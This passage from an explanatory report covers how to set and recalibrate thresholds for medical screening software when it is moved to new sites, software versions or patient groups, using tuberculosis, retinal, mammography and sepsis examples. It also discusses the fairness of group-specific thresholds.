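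### What changes when a tool moves

The simplest change is in prevalence. If a smaller share of people at the new site have the disease, but the tool's scores are distributed as before within both the ill and the healthy groups, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only the predictive values change.

Sensitivity changes when the people with the disease are different. WHO's 2021 toolkit for tuberculosis programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, points out that people whose tuberculosis is found by community screening tend to have milder disease than people who come to a clinic with symptoms. Tuberculosis patients with HIV are also less likely to have the lung cavities that stand out on an X-ray. Specificity changes when the people without the disease are different, for example because more of them smoke or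 have other lung diseases. A new scanner or a software update can shift everybody's scores at once.

The next table shows how three such changes would affect the invented programme from the first section, which screens 10,000 people at threshold A. The changed sensitivity and specificity values are also invented.

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals | Referral rate | Positive predictive value |
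|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 90 | 10 | 1,980 | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Prevalence falls to 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 1,990 | 20.4% | 2.2% |
| Milder disease, so sensitivity falls to 75% | 75 | 25 | 1,980 | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| More lookalike conditions, so specificity falls to 65% | 90 | 10 | 3,465 | 35.6% | 2.5% |

Positive predictive value falls in all three cases, so a programme cannot identify which problem it has from a fall alone. Milder disease is the hardest change to notice. It more than doubles the number of missed cases but hardly affects the referral rate, because nearly all the people referred are healthy. The programme would detect this change only by testing some of the people the tool did not flag.

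### Correcting for prevalence

The best threshold for a calibrated risk does not depend on prevalence, but a model that is calibrated in one population is often not calibrated in another. Suppose developers calibrated a model where 20% of people had the disease, and a clinic uses it where only 5% do. If each score's likelihood ratio is the same in both places, only the odds of disease in the population change, and everyone's odds change in the same proportion:

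$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

The prevalence π was 0.20 and is now 0.05, so the population odds have fallen from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The clinic therefore has to multiply everyone's odds by 0.053/0.25 = 0.21.

| Risk the model predicts | Risk in the new population |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
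| 20% | 5.0% |
| 34.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 80% | 45.7% |

A clinic that wants to refer people with a true risk of 10% or more should therefore set the threshold at 34.5% on the model's old scale. If it leaves the threshold at 10%, it will refer people whose true risk is as low as 2.3%. For people at that risk, it will make about 43 false referrals for each case found, when it meant to accept nine.

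The same formula can correct the predicted risks from a model whose developers rebalanced the training data so that half the people in it were ill. The old prevalence is then 50%, so in a population with a prevalence of 1%, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 1%.

The formula assumes that people with the disease are similar at both sites, and that people without it are too. This is reasonable if the two clinics see similar patients and the disease is just rarer at one of them. It is a poor assumption when a tool moves from a hospital to community screening, where the disease is rarer and milder. Milder cases get lower scores, so raising the threshold to 34.5% could miss many of them.

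### Recalibrating with local data

A clinic that has some outcomes of its own can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. The usual method fits a straight line on the scale of log odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The simplest version fixes the slope, *b*, at 1 and chooses the intercept, *a*, so that the average predicted risk equals the share of local people who have the disease. The clinic needs the predicted risks of a representative group and the number of people in it who are ill, but not which ones. In the example above, *a* would be about −1.56, the natural logarithm of 0.21, if the disease looked the same in both places. If it did not, *a* would differ, but the average predicted risk would still match the local share.

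Estimating the slope as well as the intercept corrects predicted risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. An overfitted model usually has a slope below 1, so its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. To estimate the slope, the clinic has to match each person's outcome to that person's prediction, and it needs more cases, spread over a range of risks. If the slope in the example were 0.7 and the intercept still −1.56, a true risk of 10% would correspond to an original prediction of 28.6% instead of 34.5%.

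Small samples make even the intercept uncertain. If a clinic finds 25 cases among 500 people, its estimated prevalence is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 7.3%. The prevalence formula gives a threshold of 44% at the low end of that interval and 26% at the high end. A clinic with so few cases should probably leave the slope unchanged.

Recalibration with a positive slope does not change the order in which the model ranks people. It can put the threshold in the right place on the local ROC curve, but it cannot improve a curve that is worse than before. If a tool's scores are not probabilities, the clinic can recalibrate using the raw score in place of the old log odds, or choose a threshold directly from the local sensitivity and specificity.

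### A retinal model that missed more than half of cases

In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on APTOS 2019, a public collection of retinal photographs, to grade eye damage from diabetes, and tested it on another, Messidor-2. They chose two thresholds using only APTOS photographs, one for a sensitivity of at least 95% and one for at least 99%, and applied them unchanged to both collections. The results are averages over three training runs.

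| | New APTOS photographs | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Threshold set for 95% sensitivity: sensitivity / specificity | 94% / 92% | 43% / 98% |
| Threshold set for 99% sensitivity: sensitivity / specificity | 99% / 82% | 68% / 87% |

At the threshold meant to find 95% of cases, the model missed 262 of the 457 Messidor-2 photographs that showed damage needing referral. Its AUC was lower, so it ranked these photographs less well. But specificity rose, which suggests that it also gave the new photographs lower scores in general. The threshold set for 99% sensitivity was a predicted risk of 1.4% on average, yet 11% of the Messidor-2 photographs below it showed damage needing referral.

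The prevalence formula would have lowered predicted risks that were already far too low. Judging from the published results, about 40% of the APTOS test photographs showed such damage, compared with 26% in Messidor-2, so the formula would have roughly halved the odds. Something other than prevalence had changed, perhaps the cameras or the way experts graded the photographs. Recalibrating the intercept on some local photographs would very probably have raised the predicted risks.

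The developers of this research model had fewer than 3,700 photographs from a single source to train and tune it. A commercial product trained on images from many cameras would probably lose less performance. Sheng and colleagues describe the results at a very similar threshold as a "high-specificity operating profile", which plays down the fact that the model missed more than half of cases. However, they also advise calibrating the threshold locally wherever high sensitivity matters.

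### Tuberculosis software in different countries

Commercial products can have the same problem. In the South African comparison of 12 tuberculosis products, Qin and colleagues found that version 7 of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3 out of 100 to flag 90% of cases, whereas it had needed a threshold of 50 in an earlier evaluation.

| Product | Borrowed threshold | Sensitivity in the earlier evaluation | Sensitivity in South Africa |
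|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 50 out of 100 | 90% | 64% |
| CAD4TB | 46 out of 100 | over 95% | 66% |
| InferRead | 0.538 | over 95% | 76% |
| qXR | 0.441 | over 95% | 83% |

A programme using CAD4TB with a threshold of 50 would have missed 93 of the 258 South African cases, when it expected to miss about 26. The software versions were the same, so the difference must come from the people, the X-ray equipment or the way the researchers confirmed tuberculosis. The last three rows use thresholds from a study in which 72% of participants were 55 or older and fewer than 1% had HIV. In South Africa, only 28% of the people with tuberculosis were that old, and at least 25% had HIV. More than half of the people with tuberculosis had no symptoms, so many probably had early disease that was hard to see.

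A lower threshold produces more false positives. At a threshold of 3, CAD4TB had a specificity of only 56% in South Africa, so nearly half of the people without tuberculosis would have gone for a sputum test. Carnimeo and colleagues describe how the Manila project, which used the same version, chose a threshold of 32 after looking at its own results.

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults at outpatient clinics in seven countries who had had a cough for at least two weeks. With each product's threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 31% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit's product also reached the 70% that WHO asks of a test for people with symptoms.

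Accuracy varied between countries and groups of patients. Setting a separate threshold for each population reduced most of these differences, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or older, or people who had had tuberculosis before. For them, the tools seem to be worse at telling who has the disease, and no threshold can correct that. (Whether a programme should use separate thresholds for such groups is a question for the next section.)

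The ranking of products also differed between the two comparisons. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB had the highest specificity of seven products among the outpatients, but ranked seventh of 12 in South Africa. A programme therefore needs evidence from people similar to those it screens, both to choose a product and to set its threshold.

### New software and new scanners

A software update can change what a score means even if the new version is better. The Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary results for two versions of CAD4TB. "Tests saved" is the share of people who would not need a sputum test because their score was below the threshold.

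| Threshold | Version 6: sensitivity | Version 6: tests saved | Version 7: sensitivity | Version 7: tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 is more accurate than version 6. At thresholds that save 55% of tests, its sensitivity is 88%, compared with 80% for version 6. However, a programme that installed the update and left its threshold at 50 would miss 10% of cases instead of 3%. It would also do far fewer tests, so its staff might be pleased with the update.

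Scores have also changed between versions of Transpara, the mammography software used in the Swedish trial, in which a second radiologist read examinations that scored 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For the 200 cancers found between screening rounds, the share was almost the same (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so the newer version ranks examinations better, but nearly all of the gain at a score of 10 was in cancers that radiologists had already caught without it.

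A threshold may not suit a new site's scanners, even if the AI is unchanged. In Grampian, in north-east Scotland, researchers ran an AI product called Mia on 55,916 past mammograms from five machines of the same model. Mia ranked the mammograms very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold its maker had set beforehand, it would have recalled 48% of the women, while radiologists had recalled 5%.

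The company then used part of the data to work out a local threshold. This helped until four of the machines received a routine software upgrade, when the AI's recall rate roughly tripled, from about 8–13% a month to 24–39%. The AI itself had not changed. The radiologists' own recall rate hardly changed, so a difference in the women being screened was probably not the reason.

The researchers needed a threshold of 0.27 for images made before the upgrade and 0.43 for images made after it. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers that screening had detected. The maker's threshold would have found 98% of those cancers but recalled half of the women, which is more than a breast screening service could recall.

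One way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same stored images with known diagnoses, and find the new threshold that gives the old sensitivity. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a similar approach, which uses an established test set to assess a new version without waiting for a trial. However, such a test set would not have revealed the problem in Grampian unless it had contained images from the upgraded machines.

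### The Epic sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a medical prediction tool failing in a new setting. It is part of the records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a high score triggers an alert.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis, compared with the 82% that would be missed by flagging 18% of patients at random.

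Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic defined its onset as the moment clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that definition learns partly to recognise what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This is a fair reply to the complaint about too many alerts, but not to the one about missed cases, because a higher threshold would have missed even more.

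*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version elsewhere that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Workloads also differed greatly at the same threshold. At two county emergency departments that used a threshold of 6 in 2023, the alert appeared in only 4.9% of visits.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. They compared the systems using, for each one, the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

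| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But local training did not put the four systems' scores on a common scale. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

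The table also shows why predictive values alone are a poor guide to how well a tool works at a new site. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's prevalence but a higher positive predictive value, because its specificity was much higher. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model finds sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital, which would help explain why the model did worse at the two sites that treat the most complicated cases.

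The definition of sepsis still matters for the second version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Of these patients, 5,832 had sepsis by the definition researchers commonly use, but only 2,366 had it by the one used in Medicare's hospital quality measure.

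The Youden index gave a threshold of 9 for the research definition of sepsis. At that threshold the model flagged about 42,000 visits, and 11.4% of them involved sepsis by that definition. By Medicare's definition the share could have been at most 5.6%, even if the model had flagged every case. A hospital that copies a threshold should therefore check which definition of the disease the original researchers used.

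### How to run a local calibration study

WHO's toolkit, written with the tropical disease research programme TDR, describes how a tuberculosis programme can find its own threshold. The main steps are these:

1. Decide where and on whom the programme will use the software. A city hospital and a rural screening campaign need separate studies.
2. Choose a design. In a cross-sectional study, the team enrols everyone who is eligible. In a case-control study, it selects people with and without tuberculosis separately, often from existing records.
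3. Work out the sample size, write the protocol and get ethical approval.
4. Take a digital X-ray of every participant, run the software on it and record the score.
5. Test sputum from every participant, whatever the score.
6. Upload the results to a free online tool, and enter the size of the population, its prevalence and the price of a test. The tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and the cost per case found at every threshold.
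7. Choose the threshold that best fits the programme's goals and budget.

The fifth step matters most because it lets the study count missed cases, but it is also the main expense. The toolkit budgets $13 for each test, about $1,000 for the ethics application and a study manager's salary. It assumes that the programme already has X-ray equipment and software. It gives no total, but the cost of testing can be calculated from its sample sizes. The table assumes an expected sensitivity of 90%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points and one test per person.

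| Study | People needed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional, prevalence 0.5% | 27,600 | $359,000 |
| Cross-sectional, prevalence 2% | 6,900 | $90,000 |
| Cross-sectional, prevalence 20% | 690 | $9,000 |
| Case-control | 276 | up to $3,600 |

Each of these studies would include 138 people with tuberculosis. Time can be as big an obstacle as money. Two sites that can each do ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need more than 17 months to test 6,900 people. WHO acknowledges that a cross-sectional study may be too expensive where prevalence is below about 1%.

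A case-control study is far cheaper because it can use people whose diagnosis is already on file, but they have to resemble the people the programme will screen. The toolkit warns against using patients from tuberculosis clinics to set a threshold for community screening. Their disease is more advanced, so the programme would set its threshold too high.

The Stop TB Partnership lists cheaper options, in which a programme keeps the threshold it started with ("set and forget"), adjusts it when something goes wrong, or refines it in planned rounds as results come in. For programmes that buy CAD4TB through the partnership's supply service, the manufacturer also does one small calibration on up to 100 X-rays with tuberculosis and 100 normal ones. A hundred cases are enough to catch a badly wrong threshold. But the measured specificity could be misleading if the "normal" X-rays exclude people with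 scars or other lung diseases, who account for many of the false alarms.

A full study looks like better value if the programme keeps the X-rays. The toolkit suggests asking participants for permission to reuse their images when the software changes. The programme can then run each new version on the same images and find a new threshold without another sputum test, as long as the people it screens and its equipment stay much the same.

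### One threshold for everyone, or one for each place?

Using the manufacturer's threshold at every site has advantages. The company can test it in one trial and submit the results to a regulator, as the maker of IDx-DR did. A clinic with no laboratory or statistician can use it on the first day. It also prevents a busy clinic from raising the threshold to shorten its waiting list and justifying the change as calibration.

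The best argument for keeping the manual's threshold is that local studies are often too small. If each clinic calibrated on a handful of cases, their thresholds would vary as much as those from the small depression samples, and some would be worse than the manual's.

The main reason to set thresholds locally is that borrowed ones can cause large errors. In South Africa, borrowed thresholds lowered sensitivity by at least 12 percentage points for qXR and by 26 or more for CAD4TB. The retinal model's sensitivity fell by 51 points. A local study with 138 cases has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very likely to improve on a borrowed threshold when the errors are this large, but a study with 20 cases might not.

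Qin and colleagues conclude that no universal threshold for tuberculosis software is appropriate at present, and WHO advises programmes to calibrate locally. The evidence supports both positions, at least for programmes that can find about a hundred cases. A programme that can find fewer would do better to start with a threshold set for the same software version in the most similar population it can find, and to change it only if its own results differ by more than chance could explain.

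Manufacturers could make thresholds much easier to move by publishing each version's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, in several kinds of population. Qin and colleagues would prefer an independent centre to do the testing, which would make the results more trustworthy. In the meantime, a company releasing an update could at least include a table matching each old threshold to a new one. It could produce the table from images it already has, without recruiting patients.

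## Using different thresholds for different groups of people

A programme can set different thresholds for men and women, or for younger and older people. Whether it should depends on two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the same score means the same risk in each group, which is a question of fact. The second is whether the same risk should lead to the same action, which is a question of values.

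Using different score thresholds for different groups can be a way of treating people alike. Suppose a score of 0.6 means a 4% risk of tuberculosis in men and a 2% risk in women. A programme that refers everyone who scores 0.6 or more is using a risk threshold of 4% for men and 2% for women. If it raises the score threshold for women until their risk at that score is also 4%, it applies the same risk threshold to both groups.

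### Four thresholds for tuberculosis in Uganda

In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people aged 15 or older in areas around Kampala. Staff set up tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs and offered a chest X-ray to passers-by, whether or not they had symptoms. The qXR software scored each X-ray from 0 to 1, and people who scored above the threshold gave sputum for an Xpert test. The team lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. They calculated thresholds for each group using data from the 45,758 people screened after the last change.

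The same score meant a higher risk for men than for women, mainly because tuberculosis was four times as common in men. Among people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59, 3.8% of the men and 1.7% of the women tested positive. Age also affected the risk at a given score. Tuberculosis was about equally common above and below 40, but 26% of people over 40 scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of younger people, probably because more of the older people had other lung conditions or scars from old tuberculosis.

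The researchers fitted a curve to the results in each group and read off the score at which 1% or 2% of people would test positive. At 2%, finding one case takes 50 tests on average.

| Group | Score for a 1% chance of a positive test | Score for a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 or older | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or older | 0.44 | 0.89 |

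The four thresholds in the last column gave a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 96.1%. A single threshold of 0.65 gave the same specificity and a sensitivity of 75.0%. The published percentages fit a total of 316 cases, of which the group thresholds found 243 and the single threshold 237. The group thresholds therefore found six more cases with no more false referrals, and using them takes almost no extra work because staff already record age and sex.

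Six cases are weak evidence, though. The researchers chose the thresholds and tested them on the same people, and four thresholds can fit chance patterns more closely than one. At the 2% level, the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and at the 1% level it was not significant (p = 0.18). When the researchers included people screened in the first five months, the gain shrank to one percentage point. The threshold of 0.89 for older women is especially doubtful, since only 93 women of any age tested positive in the study. Sung and colleagues ask for tests in other populations before programmes rely on their figures.

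A more serious weakness is that nobody tested the people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of everyone screened. Every sensitivity in the study therefore relies on the researchers' assumption that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, which they based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone. If the true share was 0.3%, which is the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 79.1% to 65.6%. The software finds about 250 cases either way, but the number it misses rises from 66 to 131. The group thresholds still find the same six extra cases, so the comparison between policies still holds.

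### Why equal risk gives unequal sensitivity

With the Ugandan thresholds, everyone gets a test at about the same risk, but the share of cases found differs between groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool screens 10,000 younger and 10,000 older people, and 200 in each group have the disease. The tool separates high risk from low risk clearly in younger people, but less clearly in older people, whose X-rays often show other conditions.

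| Group | People | Predicted risk | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 |
| Younger | 2,000 | 8% | 160 |
| Older | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Older | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |
| Older | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |

With a threshold of 3% for both groups, the programme refers 2,000 people from each. It finds 80% of the cases in younger people but only 40% in older people, even though prevalence is the same.

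The programme could equalise sensitivity by lowering the threshold for older people to 2%. It would then refer 4,000 more older people and find 80 more cases, with 49 false referrals for each additional case. A threshold of 3% implies that the programme accepts about 32 false referrals per case. Alternatively, it could equalise sensitivity at 40% by turning away half of the younger people with an 8% risk, while still referring older people with a 4% risk.

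A gap in sensitivity between groups does not prove that a threshold is unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that such gaps reflect the shape of each group's risk distribution more than the quality of the decisions. They are still worth measuring, because a large gap can reveal a group for which the tool works badly.

The Ugandan results for men and women show the same conflict. The next table is calculated from the published test results, with thresholds rounded to the nearest tenth. It counts only cases that the sputum test confirmed.

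| Policy | Threshold (men / women) | Share of cases found (men / women) | Positive tests just above the threshold (men / women) | Tests | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 0.6 / 0.6 | 83% / 80% | 4.5% / 1.8% | 2,209 | 315 |
| Similar risk | 0.5 / 0.8 | 87% / 75% | 3.8% / 3.9% | 2,130 | 320 |
| Similar sensitivity | 0.5 / 0.4 | 87% / 86% | 3.8% / 1.2% | 2,878 | 330 |

(The risks are above 2% because the table includes the first five months, when a larger share of people had tuberculosis.)

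Replacing a single score threshold with separate thresholds that represent similar risks for men and women finds slightly more cases with slightly fewer tests, but it widens the gap between men and women from 4 points to 11. Closing the gap takes 748 more tests on women and finds 10 more cases, or about 75 tests per additional case. Testing men who scored from 0.3 to 0.49 instead would take only 36 tests per additional case.

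The gap in sensitivity between men and women also depends on how common tuberculosis is among low scorers, whom nobody tested. If 0.1% of low scorers of each sex had tuberculosis, the similar-risk policy would find about 81% of all cases in men and 59% in women. If low-scoring men were four times as likely as low-scoring women to have it, the figures would be about 78% and 67%. Programme staff would need to know the rate among low scorers of each sex before they could choose thresholds that give equal sensitivity.

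### The case for each policy

The argument for referring people at the same level of risk in every group comes from the formula for the threshold. If the harm of referring a healthy person and the benefit of referring an ill one are each the same in every group, referral becomes worthwhile at the same risk in every group. Any other rule means referring some people who can expect more harm than benefit, or not referring some who can expect to benefit overall.

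Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give an example from diabetes screening. They used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and ethnicity, and took 1.5% as the risk above which a blood test is worthwhile. Using that threshold for everyone would miss 1.7% of White people with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian people with it. To miss 0.7% in both groups, a screening programme would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for White people and raise it to 2.5% for Asian people, so it would miss more cases in the minority group. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then go without a test that a White patient with a 1% risk would get.

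Testing the same proportion of each group has a similar effect. At a threshold of 1.5%, the programme would test 93% of Asian people and 76% of White people. Testing the 85% of each group at highest risk would again put the thresholds at about 2.5% for Asian people and 1% for White people.

The case for equal sensitivity starts from the person who is ill. A woman with tuberculosis may reasonably ask why the programme is less likely to find her disease than a man's, and hearing that women's risks are distributed differently will not reassure her much. Some people consider equal sensitivity a duty whatever the results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think that position is defensible, but they want its supporters to acknowledge its drawbacks. Equal sensitivity also puts pressure on developers, because they cannot easily meet the target with a tool that works badly for one group.

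That pressure is useful, but publishing each group's sensitivity can create it. Using the same risk threshold for every group seems the better starting point for choosing whom to refer, as long as the harms and benefits are equal across groups.

The benefit of finding a case often differs between groups. Suppose that benefit is 49 times the harm of a false referral, which gives a risk threshold of 2%. In a group whose members rarely see a doctor, a missed case may stay hidden much longer. If that doubles the benefit of finding one, the threshold for that group falls to about 1%. This is a reason to use different risk thresholds, but not to aim for equal sensitivity, which these thresholds would produce only by coincidence.

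Poor access to care can also make the formula give too high a threshold. If half the people referred never reach the clinic, both the benefit and the harm of a referral are halved, and the threshold stays at 2%. But if that half have the follow-up test and then cannot afford treatment, only the benefit is halved, and the formula gives about 4%. Using that threshold would withhold referrals from people whom the health system already serves badly, so it would be better to pay for their treatment.

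Net benefit can hide this kind of disadvantage, because a policy of referring no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, however many of its members are ill. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes a version that gives a healthy, unreferred person a value of 1 and a missed case a value of 0. With prevalence π, it works out as

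$$\text{subgroup net benefit}=1-\pi+\lambda\times\text{net benefit}$$

where λ is the share of the loss from a missed case that finding it would prevent. If no one is referred, the result is 0.98 in a group with 2% prevalence and 0.92 in a group with 8%. A planner can then see which group is worse off and decide whether to give it priority.

When places are limited, giving priority to one group usually means a smaller total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to make a similar choice about how to divide free rides to court between Black and White residents. Only 19% chose the plan that got the most people to court. The survey was small and the stakes were different, but it suggests that a health service shouldn't assume the public wants it to maximise the number of cases found.

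### When records understate disease

Both policies require accurate records of who is ill. If the records miss more disease in one group than in another, the predicted risks for that group will be too low, and so will its referral rate.

Suppose doctors have diagnosed 90% of the people with diabetes in one group and 60% in another, and developers train a tool on those diagnoses. A predicted risk of 5% then corresponds to a true risk of 5.6% in the well-served group and 8.3% in the underserved one. The tool will look well calibrated in both groups to anyone who checks it against the same records. Equal measured sensitivity doesn't rule out this problem, because the undiagnosed cases are missing from that calculation too.

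The American diabetes survey gave everyone a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, so researchers can check a model trained on diagnoses against the blood test results. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated true risk in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people. Including ethnicity in the model did not solve the problem. Unequal access to doctors probably explains part of the difference.

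The remedy is to test a random sample from each group, including people with low scores, and to weight the results as in any study with partial verification. If a programme can't do that, it should at least avoid raising the threshold for a group because few cases have been recorded in that group.

### Gaps measured in eye screening

The largest recent comparison of groups comes from the diabetic eye screening programme in north-east London. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial products on images from 202,886 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. The products would decide which images a human needs to grade, so a false positive means an unnecessary human reading, not a hospital appointment. These are the results for four of them, leaving out visits that the human graders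 judged ungradable when calculating sensitivity:

| Product | Sensitivity (White / Black patients) | False positive rate (White / Black patients) |
|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% / 83.9% | 54.4% / 37.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 80.3% | 32.5% / 23.6% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% / 98.5% | 35.8% / 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 84.0% | 10.0% / 16.3% |

DRISTi and Retmarker missed more disease in Black patients but raised fewer false alarms, as would happen if the threshold were too high for this group. EyeArt and MONA had the opposite pattern. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would narrow the sensitivity gap with DRISTi or Retmarker but widen it with EyeArt or MONA, so a programme can't use one product's rule about groups for another product.

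Gaps between age groups were harder to correct. MONA found 88.5% of referable disease in people aged 30 to 44 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or older, and it had more false positives in the older group (16.9%, compared with 11.4%). A different threshold for the older group could find more disease only by adding false positives, or reduce false positives only by missing more disease. Tuberculosis software had a similar problem with older people in the seven-country comparison and in the South African one by Qin and colleagues.

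Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that performance was equitable. That conclusion is reasonable for moderate and severe damage, because each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups, and by at most seven in the oldest patients. Human graders also did worse with older patients. Among patients with the most serious active disease, they referred 99.4% of the youngest at first reading, but 91.7% of those aged 75 or older. Most of the larger gaps were in patients with mild damage and signs of disease at the centre of the retina, but these patients still need a referral. Retmarker missed about one in five Black patients with referable disease, compared with one in eight White patients.

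### Using race and sex in a threshold

If risk differs between ethnic groups, a model that leaves out ethnicity can give the same score to patients whose actual risks differ. In the diabetes example, such a model estimates a risk of 1.15% for a slim 30-year-old Asian patient, when the true figure for such patients is close to 2%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that, with this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that would benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have a test that was not worthwhile.

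England's eye screening programme faces a similar choice. Since October 2023 it has invited people with diabetes every two years instead of every year if their last two screens were clear. Pitt, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) simulated this rule in *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity*, using the records of 105,083 people in north-east London, of whom 3,694 later developed sight-threatening disease.

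| Who is still invited every year | Appointments | Delayed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 432,312 | 0 |
| No one | 199,776 | 1,444 (39%) |
| People at highest risk by age, attendance, and type and duration of diabetes | 237,755 | 1,179 (32%) |
| The same, with ethnicity added | 238,021 | 994 (27%) |
| People with a high points score for age, duration of diabetes and ethnicity | 245,270 | 933 (25%) |

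Adding ethnicity prevented 185 delays but required 266 more appointments. Blood sugar and blood pressure were poor substitutes because using them delayed 31% of diagnoses. The points score also made risk more even between groups. Under the two-year rule, Black patients over 40 who had had diabetes for more than ten years were 3.3 times as likely to have sight-threatening disease at an appointment as the lowest-risk White patients. With the score, they were 1.6 times as likely.

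A model with ethnicity, blood sugar and blood pressure together still delayed 38% of diagnoses, which fits less well with the other results and suggests that the fitted models were not very stable. But adding ethnicity also lowered the share of delayed diagnoses in south-east London, from 27% to 23%. The simulation assumes that people would attend as before, and the score needs complete records of ethnicity, which some programmes lack.

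Using race raises serious objections even where it improves predictions. It can encourage the belief that racial groups differ biologically, when the cause of a difference may be poverty or poor care, and it can deepen distrust among patients who already have reason for it. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that more and more institutions and specialties are giving up tools that use race. The best solution is to measure whatever race stands in for. Where that is not yet possible, a programme should compare the cases the tool misses with and without race before removing it.

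American law also limits the choice. A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health services that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", which Fierce Healthcare reports include tools for screening and risk prediction. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such characteristics as inputs, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. In an American clinic, this duty would cover the Ugandan thresholds, which use age and sex, but the rule doesn't ban those inputs outright. A court in Tennessee struck down some provisions of the wider rule in October 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force.

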